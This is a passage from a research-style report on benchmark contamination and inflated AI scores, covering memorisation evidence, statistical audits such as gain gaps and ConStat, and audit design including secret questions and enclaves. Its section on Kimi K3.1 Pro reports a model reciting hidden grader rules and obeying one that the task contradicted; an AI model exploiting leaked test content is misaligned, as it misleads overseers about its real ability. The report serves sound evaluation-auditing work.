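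These calculations treat the unrecited questions like a private split, but they are not a random sample. The recited questions may have been easier from the start, for instance because they cover well-known material. ERNIE may also have seen some of the questions it did not recite. In that case, the Anti-Hack score still includes points gained from the leak, and even the lower bound could be too high.

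The size of the deduction also depends on the matching rule. If reciting the question alone is enough for a deduction, ERNIE's average falls to 60.93. The researchers also deducted points for WinoGrande matches, although these are not evidence of a leak. These deductions account for more than a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hidden rules

A finished model can also reveal test content while it works. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported signs of this in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They used Terminal-Bench, which gives agents practical computer tasks and grades the results with tests the agents cannot see. In 23.3% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's attempts, its output included rules from these hidden tests as though they were part of its instructions, which never happened with its predecessor,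 Kimi K3. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of the rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the original rule.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of this experiment. The researchers first let both models solve tasks normally, then tried a second method in which they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it would go on to list its instructions. An automatic judge looked for hidden rules that the model had not received:

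| Tasks with at least one apparent hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal solving | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed a range of notes for each voice as if the task had specified them, and all four ranges matched the hidden test. Music textbooks give conventional ranges for these voices, so one match like this could be an informed guess. In a scientific task, the model considered an extra correction that seemed physically justified, but decided that its instructions prohibited it. The instructions contained no such prohibition, and the hidden test accepted its answer.

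Comparing the newer model with Kimi K3 helps separate recall from guesswork. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the two models share a base and differ mainly in that the newer one had much more reinforcement learning. If both were equally good at guessing what a test might require, they should have stated similar numbers of hidden rules. The difference suggests that the newer model learned the test content, or something close to it, during the later training. It may instead be better at anticipating requirements, but that would not explain why it kept following a rule that the task contradicted.

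Neither experiment shows how many tasks Kimi K3.1 Pro passed because it recalled these rules. It might have passed some of those tasks anyway, and it could recall a rule and still fail.

### When a model recites nothing

For Kimi, checking normal solving alone would have found hidden rules in 14% of tasks, while the other method found them in more than half. A model can also learn from paraphrased questions, or remember an answer without the exact wording around it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* therefore warns that a leak rate of zero does not mean the training data was clean.

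Researchers who compare finished code with the official solution face the same problem. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity between agents' successful solutions and the official ones. This is evidence against word-for-word copying, but the paper acknowledges that it does not rule out contamination. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from a specification, found much more overlap. It measured the share of each program's overlapping 12-token sequences that also appeared in the original code. For Claude Fable 5, this share was more than half on 30 tasks, with a maximum of 98%. For eight other models, it never exceeded half.

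In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for both traces and score gaps on SWE-Bench Verified. Experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece and checked its replies for details they had not yet revealed. Every model tested showed signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks and reproduced parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

The first figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it can sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models identified the correct file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-Bench Verified, but also up to 53% of the time elsewhere.

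Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Four models' scores on SWE-Bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. On tasks created after the models' release, the same changes did not lower scores, although the models took more steps to finish. The disguise therefore does not seem to make tasks much harder, and familiarity is a better explanation for the drop.

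But some of that familiarity is useful. A programmer who knows Django well will fix its bugs faster than one who has never seen it, but would also struggle if someone renamed everything in the code. A model's knowledge of Django is part of its skill if the score is meant to predict performance on Django, but not if it is meant to predict performance on a company's private code.

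## Calculating how much of a gain is inflated

The simplest way to estimate the inflated share of a gain is to compare two successive models from one developer on two tests. The published results for GSM8K and its rebuilt copy, GSM1k, include several such pairs of models.

### A worked example from GSM1k

Meta's Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are base models of similar size from successive generations. Zhang and colleagues gave both models both tests in 2024, using one prompt and one scoring program:

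| | GSM8K | GSM1k | Level gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.1% | 11.6% | 2.5 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 points |
| Gain | 36.1 points | 33.2 points | |

gain gap = 36.1 − 33.2 = 2.9 points

inflated share = 2.9 ÷ 36.1 = 8%

This example is historical, since both models are long out of date and both tests are too easy for today's leading models. At face value, 92% of the gain on GSM8K also appeared on problems that neither model could have seen.

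The gain gap also equals the newer model's level gap minus the older model's (5.4 − 2.5 = 2.9), so a difference in difficulty between the two tests cancels out if it affects both models' scores equally.

Inflation that both models share cancels out in the same way. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 scored 5 and 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which suggests that both GSM8K scores were inflated. From Phi-1.5 to Phi-2, scores rose by 24.2 points on GSM8K and 23.0 on GSM1k, so only 5% of the GSM8K gain is inflated. A small inflated share means the progress was mostly real, even if both scores were too high.

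### Differences in difficulty that do not cancel

A harder test rarely lowers every model's score by the same number of points. The drop is small for models that can solve almost everything, and also for models that can solve almost nothing, since they have few points to lose. The log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), allows for this by stretching differences near 0% and 100%.

Suppose an audit test is harder than the headline benchmark by a constant 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and that no score is inflated. Three invented models would then score as follows:

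| | Headline benchmark | Audit test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak model | 20% | 13.2% |
| Middling model | 50% | 37.8% |
| Strong model | 90% | 84.5% |

Nothing was inflated, so the formula should give an inflated share of 0% for both gains. From the weak model to the middling one, the headline score rises by 30 points and the audit score by 24.6, and the formula gives 18%. From the middling model to the strong one, the headline score rises by 40 points and the audit score by 46.7, and the formula gives −17%.

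The two Llama models fall in the lower half of the range, where this error looks like inflation. On the log-odds scale, the gain is 1.82 on both GSM8K (from −1.81 to 0.01) and GSM1k (from −2.03 to −0.21), so the whole 8% could come from the choice of scale.

We can't tell from two models' scores which scale is right. The log-odds scale also assumes, among other things, that scores can range from 0% to 100%. But random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If an estimate differs greatly between the two scales, the evidence for inflation is weak.

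Neither scale works well near the ceiling. On the percentage-point scale, a model that scored 96% can gain at most 4 more points on the headline benchmark, however much of it the next version memorises, while its audit score may still have plenty of room to rise. The log-odds scale gives more weight to those last few points, but it also magnifies chance differences. A rise from 99% to 99.5% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, although on GSM8K it amounts to only six or seven questions.

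### The smallest gap the tests can detect

Scores also vary by chance, depending on which questions are in the test. For a score p on n questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of this random error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and GSM1k has 1,205. For a model that gets 80% right on both, the standard error of the level gap is

√(0.16 / 1,319 + 0.16 / 1,205) = 1.6 points

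A gain gap combines four scores, so its standard error is √2 times that of a gap between two scores, or about 2.25 points if both models score around 80%. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so gain gaps under about 4 points are indistinguishable from chance.

For the Llama pair, the gain gap is 2.9 points, with a standard error of 2.4 points. This gives a range of about −2 to 8 points for the gap and roughly −5% to 20% for the inflated share. The share's range would be much wider for a pair with a smaller headline gain, because the same random error would be divided by fewer points.

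Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends calculating the smallest difference a test could reliably detect before running it. By the usual standard, an audit should have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. For two models scoring near 80% on tests of this size, that is 6.3 points. Reliably detecting a gain gap of 2 points would take around 12,500 questions in each test.

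Auditors can get more precision from the same questions by comparing the two models question by question. Hard questions tend to defeat both models, so part of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. For two models' scores x and y on the same n questions, Jarmak gives the variance (the squared standard error) of the average difference as

(variance of x + variance of y − 2 × covariance of x and y) / n

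The covariance measures how much the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 on both tests, the standard error of the gain gap falls from 2.25 points to about 1.6. This calculation requires each model's result on every question, but published tables usually give only totals. It can also pair results only within each test, because a GSM8K question has no exact counterpart in GSM1k.

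These formulas allow for luck in individual answers but not for a change in prompt or server settings that affects many answers at once. Repeated runs can reveal some of this variation. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified tasks, in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one of Jarmak's experiments, one system led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the lead fell to 0.0035 when each system ran three times.

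The p-values in the GSM1k results table are one-tailed, but Zhang and colleagues describe them as two-tailed, meaning that they count differences in either direction. This could mislead anyone repeating these calculations. For Llama 2 7B's level gap, for example, the table gives 2.9%, where a two-tailed test would give about 5.8%.

### Predicting a score from other models

With enough reference models, auditors can measure how scores on the two tests relate, rather than assume that the difference in difficulty is constant on a particular scale. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) developed a statistical test based on this idea in *ConStat*. They call any unexplained excess on the benchmark "contamination", whatever caused it. In this report's terms, the excess is an estimate of score inflation relative to other models.

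The method has four steps:

1. Auditors score a set of reference models on the benchmark and on a reference test of the same skill. The researchers used 20 models from developers such as Meta, Microsoft, Google and Mistral, and added an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. They rank the scores on each test separately and match them by rank, so that the tenth-best score on the reference test goes with the tenth-best on the benchmark. A smooth curve through these pairs converts any reference-test score into an expected benchmark score.
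3. They find the expected benchmark score for the model under investigation and subtract it from the actual score. The difference is the excess.
4. They repeat the calculation many times with random selections of the reference models and questions, drawn so that some appear more than once and others not at all. This procedure, called a bootstrap, shows how much the excess depends on which models and questions happened to be included.

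In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test. The curve converts this to an expected 37% on the benchmark, but the model scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. The bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.01%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the excess. The level gap (72% minus 60%) is only 12 points. It understates the excess because the reference test is much easier than the benchmark.

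Simulations with uninflated models showed why the method needs these details. Comparing the two scores directly gave false alarms when one test was harder. A correction that assumed a straight-line relationship between the scores also gave false alarms when the true relationship was curved. Matching each model's own two scores, instead of matching by rank, was unreliable when the scores were noisy. Without random selection of the reference models, the statistical test greatly underestimated the uncertainty in its results. The random guesser helped when there were only a few reference models, all with similar scores.

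Dekoninck and colleagues studied single models, but auditors could apply the curve to gains as well:

adjusted gain gap = newer model's excess − older model's excess

If the older model has an excess of 2 points and the newer one has an excess of 6, the adjusted gain gap is 4 points. If the headline gain is 20 points, the inflated share is 4/20, or 20%.

### Three kinds of reference test

The meaning of an excess depends on the reference test. Dekoninck and colleagues used three kinds, which correspond to audit designs from earlier sections:

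| Reference test | What an excess suggests |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own questions, reworded by GPT-4 Turbo | The model depends on the exact wording |
| About 1,000 new questions in the benchmark's style, written by GPT-4 Turbo | The model depends on the particular questions |
| A different benchmark of the same skill, such as MathQA for GSM8K | The model's advantage does not extend beyond this benchmark |

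To check the method, the researchers contaminated copies of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 by fine-tuning them on half of a benchmark's questions, in either original or reworded form. They measured the true effect of contamination as the difference in scores between that half and the other half. They trained 70 models and excluded nine whose training had ended badly.

With the newly written questions, the method detected 98% of the 61 remaining models. With the reworded questions, it detected 89% of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording. The best rival methods detected 71% and 85%, respectively, even though the researchers had tuned them on questions known to be clean, which real auditors seldom have.

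The estimated and true effects had a squared correlation of 0.94. These are four of the models contaminated with GSM8K:

| Model and training | True effect | Estimate from new questions | Estimate from reworded questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2, original questions | 79.4 points | 82.8 points | 40.4 points |
| Llama 2, reworded questions | 50.4 points | 55.7 points | −6.8 points |
| Phi-2, original questions, one pass | 9.0 points | 10.3 points | 3.9 points |
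| Phi-2, original questions, low learning rate | 6.5 points | 2.3 points | 0.6 points |

The last model was the only one of the 18 trained on GSM8K that the new questions failed to detect. For the other 17, the estimate was 0.6 to 6.5 points higher than the true effect. Training on half of GSM8K may also have raised scores on the other half, in which case the "true" figure is slightly too low. The method estimated large leaks well, but for leaks that added a few points, its errors could be as large as the effect.

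The researchers then applied the method to models that they had not contaminated. They found no reference model whose score depended on the exact wording of the questions, but in five cases the benchmark score exceeded the score on newly written questions. The excess was 7.6 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC and 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K.

Mistral 7B's level gap between GSM8K and GSM1k was only 2.7 points, which chance could explain. The two results are compatible within their margins of error, but the estimate depends on who writes the new questions and how. Chatbot-written questions may also be easier for the chatbot that wrote them, so the researchers advise against testing a model on questions it wrote.

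Three models near the top of a public leaderboard scored about 7 points higher on GSM8K than on the new questions. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection may be responsible. The leaderboard had thousands of entries, and some developers built models by merging existing ones and choosing settings based on benchmark scores.

The largest excesses came from comparisons with a different benchmark, and these are the hardest to interpret. Phi-2's GSM8K score was 39 points higher than its MathQA score predicted. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while the researchers' version of MathQA required it to choose between options immediately. Phi-2 was a small model trained to reason step by step, so the difference in format could plausibly explain much of the excess.

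### When every reference model is inflated

The method measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If developers have prepared so thoroughly for a benchmark that every reference score is 10 points too high, the curve will also predict scores that are 10 points too high. A new model with 10 points of inflation will then show no excess, and one with no inflation will appear to underperform by 10 points.

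Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral 7B from the set, but this test can detect only models that are more inflated than the rest. They also argue that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. That is reasonable for a buyer comparing this year's models, but relative scores don't show how much AI has improved since last year. If every developer prepares a little more each year, auditors who update their reference models will keep including the added inflation in the curve.

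One solution is to use reference models from before the benchmark existed, although these may be too weak to show how the tests relate at high scores. Another is to look for clean questions instead of clean models, as CleanScore did with its private control bank.

### A current example from FrontierCode

FrontierCode measures whether AI agents can write code that the maintainers of open-source projects would accept. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced a harder version and reported eight models' scores on both the new version and version 1.1. Version 1.1 can serve as the headline benchmark and version 2.0 as the audit test, since developers had less opportunity to prepare for version 2.0.

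| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Distance from the line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 0.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −0.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 0.3 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 0.6 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 3.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −0.6 points |
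| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 0.3 points |

The ordinary gain gap is useless here because scores are much more spread out on version 2.0 than on version 1.1. From Kimi K3 to Claude Opus 5.5, scores rise by 10.4 points on version 1.1 and 27.8 on version 2.0, which gives an inflated share of −167%.

SWE-2 nevertheless stands out. It beats Muse Wonder by 3 points on version 1.1 but trails it slightly on version 2.0. With so few models, a straight line is a safer way to predict scores than ConStat's flexible curve. The line that best fits the first five models in the table is

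predicted version 1.1 score = 37.73 + 0.366 × version 2.0 score

For SWE-2, the fitted line predicts a score of 37.73 + 0.366 × 23.9 = 46.5%. The model scored 50.0%, an excess of 3.5 points. Adding DeepSeek and Kimi to the fit lowers the prediction to 46.3% and raises the excess to 3.7 points. Including SWE-2 pulls the line toward its own score, but the excess is still 3.1 points.

The table's last column shows each model's distance from the line through the seven models other than SWE-2. All seven lie within 0.7 points of it, so SWE-2's excess is well outside the usual scatter. But seven models are a small sample, and we cannot calculate the random error in SWE-2's scores without question-by-question results.

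Even if the excess is not due to chance, it may reflect the content of the tasks. According to Cognition, the reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. The new tasks come from 55% more projects and include more security and performance work. They also have 43% more requirements that an agent must meet to score anything, with more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs rather than only where the user noticed it.

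A model that is better at small, contained changes than at large ones would have the same scores as SWE-2, without any preparation for version 1.1. To separate the two explanations, auditors could rescore the models on the version 2.0 tasks that most resemble those in version 1.1. If SWE-2 did as well on these as expected from its version 1.1 score, task content would be the better explanation. If it still fell short, overfitting would become more likely.

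The excess also doesn't show what share of a gain is inflated, because calculating that would require testing an earlier model from SWE-2's developer on both versions. If the seven other models had all been prepared equally for version 1.1, the line would include their inflation.

### Developers in place of states

A single pair of models gives a noisy estimate, as does a single state's NAEP trend. School researchers dealt with this by pooling hundreds of state trends, and reardon and colleagues note that their approach works wherever several tests overlap in time and population. A similar analysis for AI could use developers in place of states and pairs of successive models in place of two-year periods.

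Five pairs from the GSM1k results illustrate the first step:

| Developer | Older and newer model | GSM8K gain | GSM1k gain | Gain gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | 36.1 points | 33.2 points | 2.9 points |
| Microsoft | Phi-1.5, Phi-2 | 24.2 points | 23.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Google | Gemini Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.5 points | 9.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B, Mixtral 8x22B (chat versions) | 21.2 points | 21.6 points | −0.4 points |
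| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | 15.1 points | 17.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Average | | 21.4 points | 21.0 points | 0.4 points |

The average gain gap is 0.4 points, or 2% of the average headline gain. Its margin of error is at least 2 points, so these pairs are consistent with no inflation of gains or with an inflated share of about 10%.

The next step is to ask whether developers really differ. The five gaps have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, but random error alone should produce one of about 2.3. There is therefore no sign that Meta's gain was more inflated than OpenAI's. A simplified version of the schools' formula shows what to do with Meta's 2.9 points:

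estimated gap = average gap + w × (observed gap − average gap)

w = V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true gaps between developers and E is the variance due to random error. If all developers have the same true gap, V and w are both zero, and the best estimate for Meta is the average of 0.4 points. If the true gaps had a standard deviation of 2 points, w would be 4 / (4 + 5.3) = 0.43, and the estimate for Meta would be about 1.5 points.

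Five hand-picked pairs are far too few for firm conclusions. If Microsoft's pair were Phi-2 and the smallest Phi-3 model, for example, its gap would be −2.2 points instead of 1.2. The full model of reardon and colleagues also estimates how strongly true gains on the two tests are correlated, and that estimate would require at least dozens of pairs.

AI results also violate some of the statistical model's assumptions. All the developers' models answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set of questions could shift every gap in the same direction. Developers also learn from one another and train on one another's outputs, so they are less independent than states. Auditors would have to leave out any pair where the benchmark or harness changed between the two models, as the school researchers did with states that had changed their exams.

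The pooled estimate is best for describing the industry as a whole. Jarmak warns against publishing a "corrected" leaderboard, because inflation varies by model and the corrections would look more precise than they are.

### The same practice for every model

All the calculations so far need a second test. Giving models equal practice, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, requires only the headline benchmark. Researchers call this approach "train-before-test".

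Suppose an older model scores 50% and a newer one 70%. Evaluators fine-tune both on the same practice material, and the scores rise to 66% and 74%. The gain has shrunk from 20 points to 8, which suggests that 12 points, or 60% of the original gain, came from the newer model having already practiced more than the older one.

Equal practice addresses a kind of inflation that rebuilt tests such as GSM1k can miss. Developers can give a model this advantage without using any test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to rank web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. The method compares 10 million documents with the examples directly, then trains a classifier to rank the rest of a pool of billions. Even the top-ranked documents resembled the examples only moderately, so a search for copied questions would probably find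 little.

The original form of train-before-test needs suitable practice material for every benchmark. Wang and Heckel avoid this requirement by training on the benchmark's own questions, using the answer to only one of them. On a reasoning benchmark, they found this method more stable than ordinary fine-tuning.

They also checked whether equal practice made different tests agree. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematical word problems, but the rankings of models on the two differed considerably before practice. After the models practiced on each test, the rankings were much more alike, which supports the idea that unequal familiarity had caused part of the disagreement. Unequal familiarity might also explain part of the large excesses that ConStat found when it used MathQA to predict GSM8K scores.

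Equal practice does not erase memorised answers, so a model that has seen the test may keep its advantage. If both models approach 100% after practice, the gain can also shrink even if it was not inflated. Evaluators must be able to train every model, so they cannot use this method on closed models unless the developer provides a way to train them. Training can also damage a model's other abilities.

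Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, the result shows how well models perform after equal preparation, which is useful for measuring progress in the underlying skill. A customer who will use a model as sold may care more about its score before the extra practice, since a model that can already handle a task is more useful to that customer than one that needs practice first.

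## What a credible audit requires

An audit can find inflation where there is none or miss real inflation. Each requirement in this table guards against an error that either occurred in earlier audits or took work to avoid.

| Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| A domain stated in advance | Counting a difference in subject matter as inflation |
| Evidence that the two tests are equally hard | Counting extra difficulty as inflation |
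| Control questions or models that no leak could have reached | Treating inflation that every model shares as normal |
| The same harness, tools and effort on both tests | Counting a better setup as a better model |
| Enough questions | Reporting luck as inflation, or overlooking real inflation |
| A first measurement before the benchmark becomes a target | Starting from a score that is already too high |
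| Repeated rounds with some questions in common | Counting an easier batch of questions as progress |
| An analysis fixed in advance | Choosing the calculation that gives the preferred answer |
| Publication of null results | Making inflation look more common than it is |

### Matching the two tests

The stated domain should be specific enough to settle whether a particular skill counts, such as knowing Django's code by heart. Otherwise, auditors may agree on every score and still disagree about inflation, as the two sides in Texas could.

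The surest way to match difficulty is to divide one pool of questions at random. Auditors of an existing benchmark instead have to write new questions and show that they are equally hard. A trial as small as GSM1k's, which had 14 people, is weak evidence of equal difficulty even if it finds no difference. The largest difference that the trial could not rule out is more useful to report. If that difference is 4 points, a level gap of 3 points is no evidence of inflation.

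School test developers try out their questions on a sample of students before using them. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar checks for AI. For example, if strong models do no better than weak ones on a question, its answer key may be wrong. Auditors can run these checks on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without sending the questions to another company.

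Developers often argue that a standard harness understates their models' abilities. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that outside auditors run both the company's preferred setup and a standard one, and report both scores. Either setup can be used to calculate an inflated share, as long as both models take both tests with the same one.

### Starting early and repeating the test

An audit needs a score for the older model from before anyone had a reason to prepare for the benchmark, like the scores GIM's makers collected before publication. An auditor who starts after a benchmark becomes popular can still test older models on it, but can be certain that nobody prepared a model for it only if the model was trained before the benchmark appeared.

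Later rounds need fresh questions, and a fresh batch may be easier or harder than the last. Repeating some questions from round to round, as school exams do, lets auditors measure the difference. Repeated questions can leak, however, so testing companies watch for any that suddenly become easier relative to the rest. Jiang and colleagues recommend the same check for AI benchmarks.

AI auditors can also check whether a new batch of questions is harder than the last by giving both to archived open-weight models, which stay the same from year to year. School researchers can't do this with students, since third-graders tested in 1986 had learned more by 1990. If several archived models score 5 points lower on this year's batch than on last year's, this year's batch is harder. Closed models are less dependable because their developers can change or withdraw them.

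### Fixing the analysis in advance

Auditors can defend many different choices, and some of those choices determine the result. The inflated share of the gain from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B was 8% when measured in percentage points and zero when measured in log-odds. An auditor who saw both figures before choosing a scale could report either in good faith. Auditors should therefore specify the models, the scale, the number of attempts and the treatment of failed runs in a written plan before anyone sees a score.

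Publishing null results matters because even sound audits sometimes give false alarms. If 20 auditors each examine one uninflated benchmark and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, on average one of them will find inflation. If only that auditor publishes, every published audit will report inflation. Developers who sponsor audits, by contrast, have an incentive to publish only the reassuring ones.

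### Keeping the questions secret

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, conclude that AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than human exams, because a company that runs a closed model could log the questions and later train on them. The company receives every question word for word, whereas a student can remember only a few after an exam.

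**Contracts.** The usual protection is an agreement that the company will not keep the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that such agreements have long kept outsiders' questions confidential at Google. But *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' privacy inadequately. An auditor cannot search a company's servers, so a breach might never be discovered.

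A contract can still make the promise more precise than the verbal agreement over FrontierMath. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights and how information will be handled before a review begins, partly so that a developer cannot restrict access partway through. For a benchmark audit, the contract should also forbid staff from reading the questions and writing similar ones, which deleting the logs afterwards would not undo.

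**Reserve questions.** *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that MLCommons, an industry consortium, built its safety benchmark AILuminate with spare sets of prompts that it can rotate into use. A reserve limits the damage from a leak, as long as the auditors notice the leak or replace questions on a fixed schedule. They should select the reserve in the same random draw as the questions it replaces, because otherwise the replacement may change the test's difficulty.

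The strictest rule is to send each question to a given company only once. The older and newer models can take the same batch in the same week, because questions sent to a finished model can affect only models trained later. The drawback is that an audit with four rounds needs four times as many questions.

**Delayed release.** Publishing a batch of questions after its last use lets outsiders check the answers and repeat the test on open models, as they now can with GSM1k. But developers can also train on the published questions, which may raise their models' scores on the next batch if it is written the same way. Auditors planning several rounds should therefore wait until the final round is over before publishing any batch.

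A newer method avoids sending the developer readable questions. The developer puts its model and the evaluator puts its questions into an enclave, a protected area of a computer that neither can look into. Each side approves the code that runs there, and cryptographic checks confirm that the material stays private. In the pilot that Isaac and colleagues describe, Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's parameters.

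OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, ran unreleased questions from MLCommons on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and how Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own questions. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces research on similar methods for the US government.

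The pilot covered one of Google's smaller models, and the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud service. The evaluators therefore still depended on Google for hardware, although the cryptographic checks reduced how much they had to take on trust.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them. OpenAI found serious faults in SWE-Bench Verified by reading its tasks and hidden tests. If the benchmark had been secret, outsiders would have had to trust its makers to find and admit those faults.

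Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public, as a compromise. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

The paper compares several tests by what they keep secret and what they publish. The College Board keeps current SAT questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST tests face recognition on images that companies never see, and reports its methods and results in detail. By contrast, Stanford's HELM, a collection of language benchmarks, publishes nearly all its prompts, outputs and scoring code. This makes its results easy to check, but it also makes it easy to train models on the questions.

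Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards show why private questions alone do not make a test trustworthy. The company keeps its questions private and tries to exclude models that may have seen them. But it also sells training data to developers. If that data resembles the test questions, those developers will have an advantage that outsiders cannot detect.

An audit of gains must give older and newer models comparable questions that neither has practised on. Some researchers would publish the whole test, arguing that hidden questions favour whoever has privileged access, and would add new questions continually to deal with contamination. That works for a benchmark that only needs to rank current models, but it suits an audit of gains less well.

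The compromise has official support. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that its Canadian counterpart has argued for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, with "selective disclosure" of material that could cause misuse or contamination.

Requiring a public design would rule out some figures that companies now advertise. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for its predecessor, but Ganhotra points out that the company disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how it was checked. He proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks. The trail would include the results of manual reviews, any hidden requirements in the tests, the precautions against leaks and a separate score on the cleanest questions.

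Auditors who apply the Stanford proposal literally would keep too much secret, because Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content to be withheld. Automatic scoring wrongly failed many of Claude 3 Opus's correct answers on GSM1k, and outsiders can find that kind of error only if they know the rule. An audit can publish its general scoring rule and keep the individual answers and tests private.

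The case for hiding how much each part of a test counts is stronger. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting a worker's tasks, so the worker has to spread effort across all the tasks. This can work better than any scheme that discloses the weights when the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks come easily. But changing the weights also changes what the score measures.

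### A simulated market for benchmarks

Dave and colleagues studied that effect in an October 2026 simulation. Six imaginary developers competed for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Each developer's model had six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. Language models made decisions for the developers, investors and a regulator, while the customers followed fixed rules.

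In the simulation, a benchmark score is a weighted sum of the six abilities. Customers' satisfaction depends on the same abilities, weighted by what each group needs. The researchers measured the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matched most closely. They represented private questions mainly by giving the private version of each benchmark slightly different weights from the public version.

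Moving from public to private questions narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, and did so in all ten runs. The main cause is simple arithmetic:

change in score = Σ ability × (private weight − public weight)

The clinical benchmark mostly measured knowledge, but the simulated developers had invested more in reasoning. Suppose a model scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning, and the public test weights them 65% and 35%. Its overall score is 57. If the private questions happen to weight them equally, the score rises to 60, even though neither the model nor its users' satisfaction has changed.

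In another condition, private questions kept the same weights as public ones, and no benchmark's gap consistently widened or narrowed. This is a reason to divide one pool of questions at random instead of writing the private questions separately. The simulation represented contamination, coaching and differences between questions as a single change in weights, so this result does not show that a random split would fail to catch contamination.

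A simulation like this can show that an effect is possible and which assumptions produce it, but not how many real benchmarks would behave this way. When the researchers changed the starting set of benchmarks in a version with rule-based developers, the clinical and legal gaps never widened. When they counted only the customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed sides. They write that the simulation "predicts no real market" and describe it as a way to generate hypotheses.

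### Keeping the stakes low

Developers can target a ranked test even when its questions are secret. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to memorise. Truong and colleagues recount that Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest result. An auditor can prevent this by selecting the models itself from those publicly available and allowing one entry for each.

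A published ranking of audit scores would still give developers a reason to prepare for the audit. So would a ranking by inflated share, because a developer could improve its position either by inflating its headline score less or by training for the audit, which may be easier.

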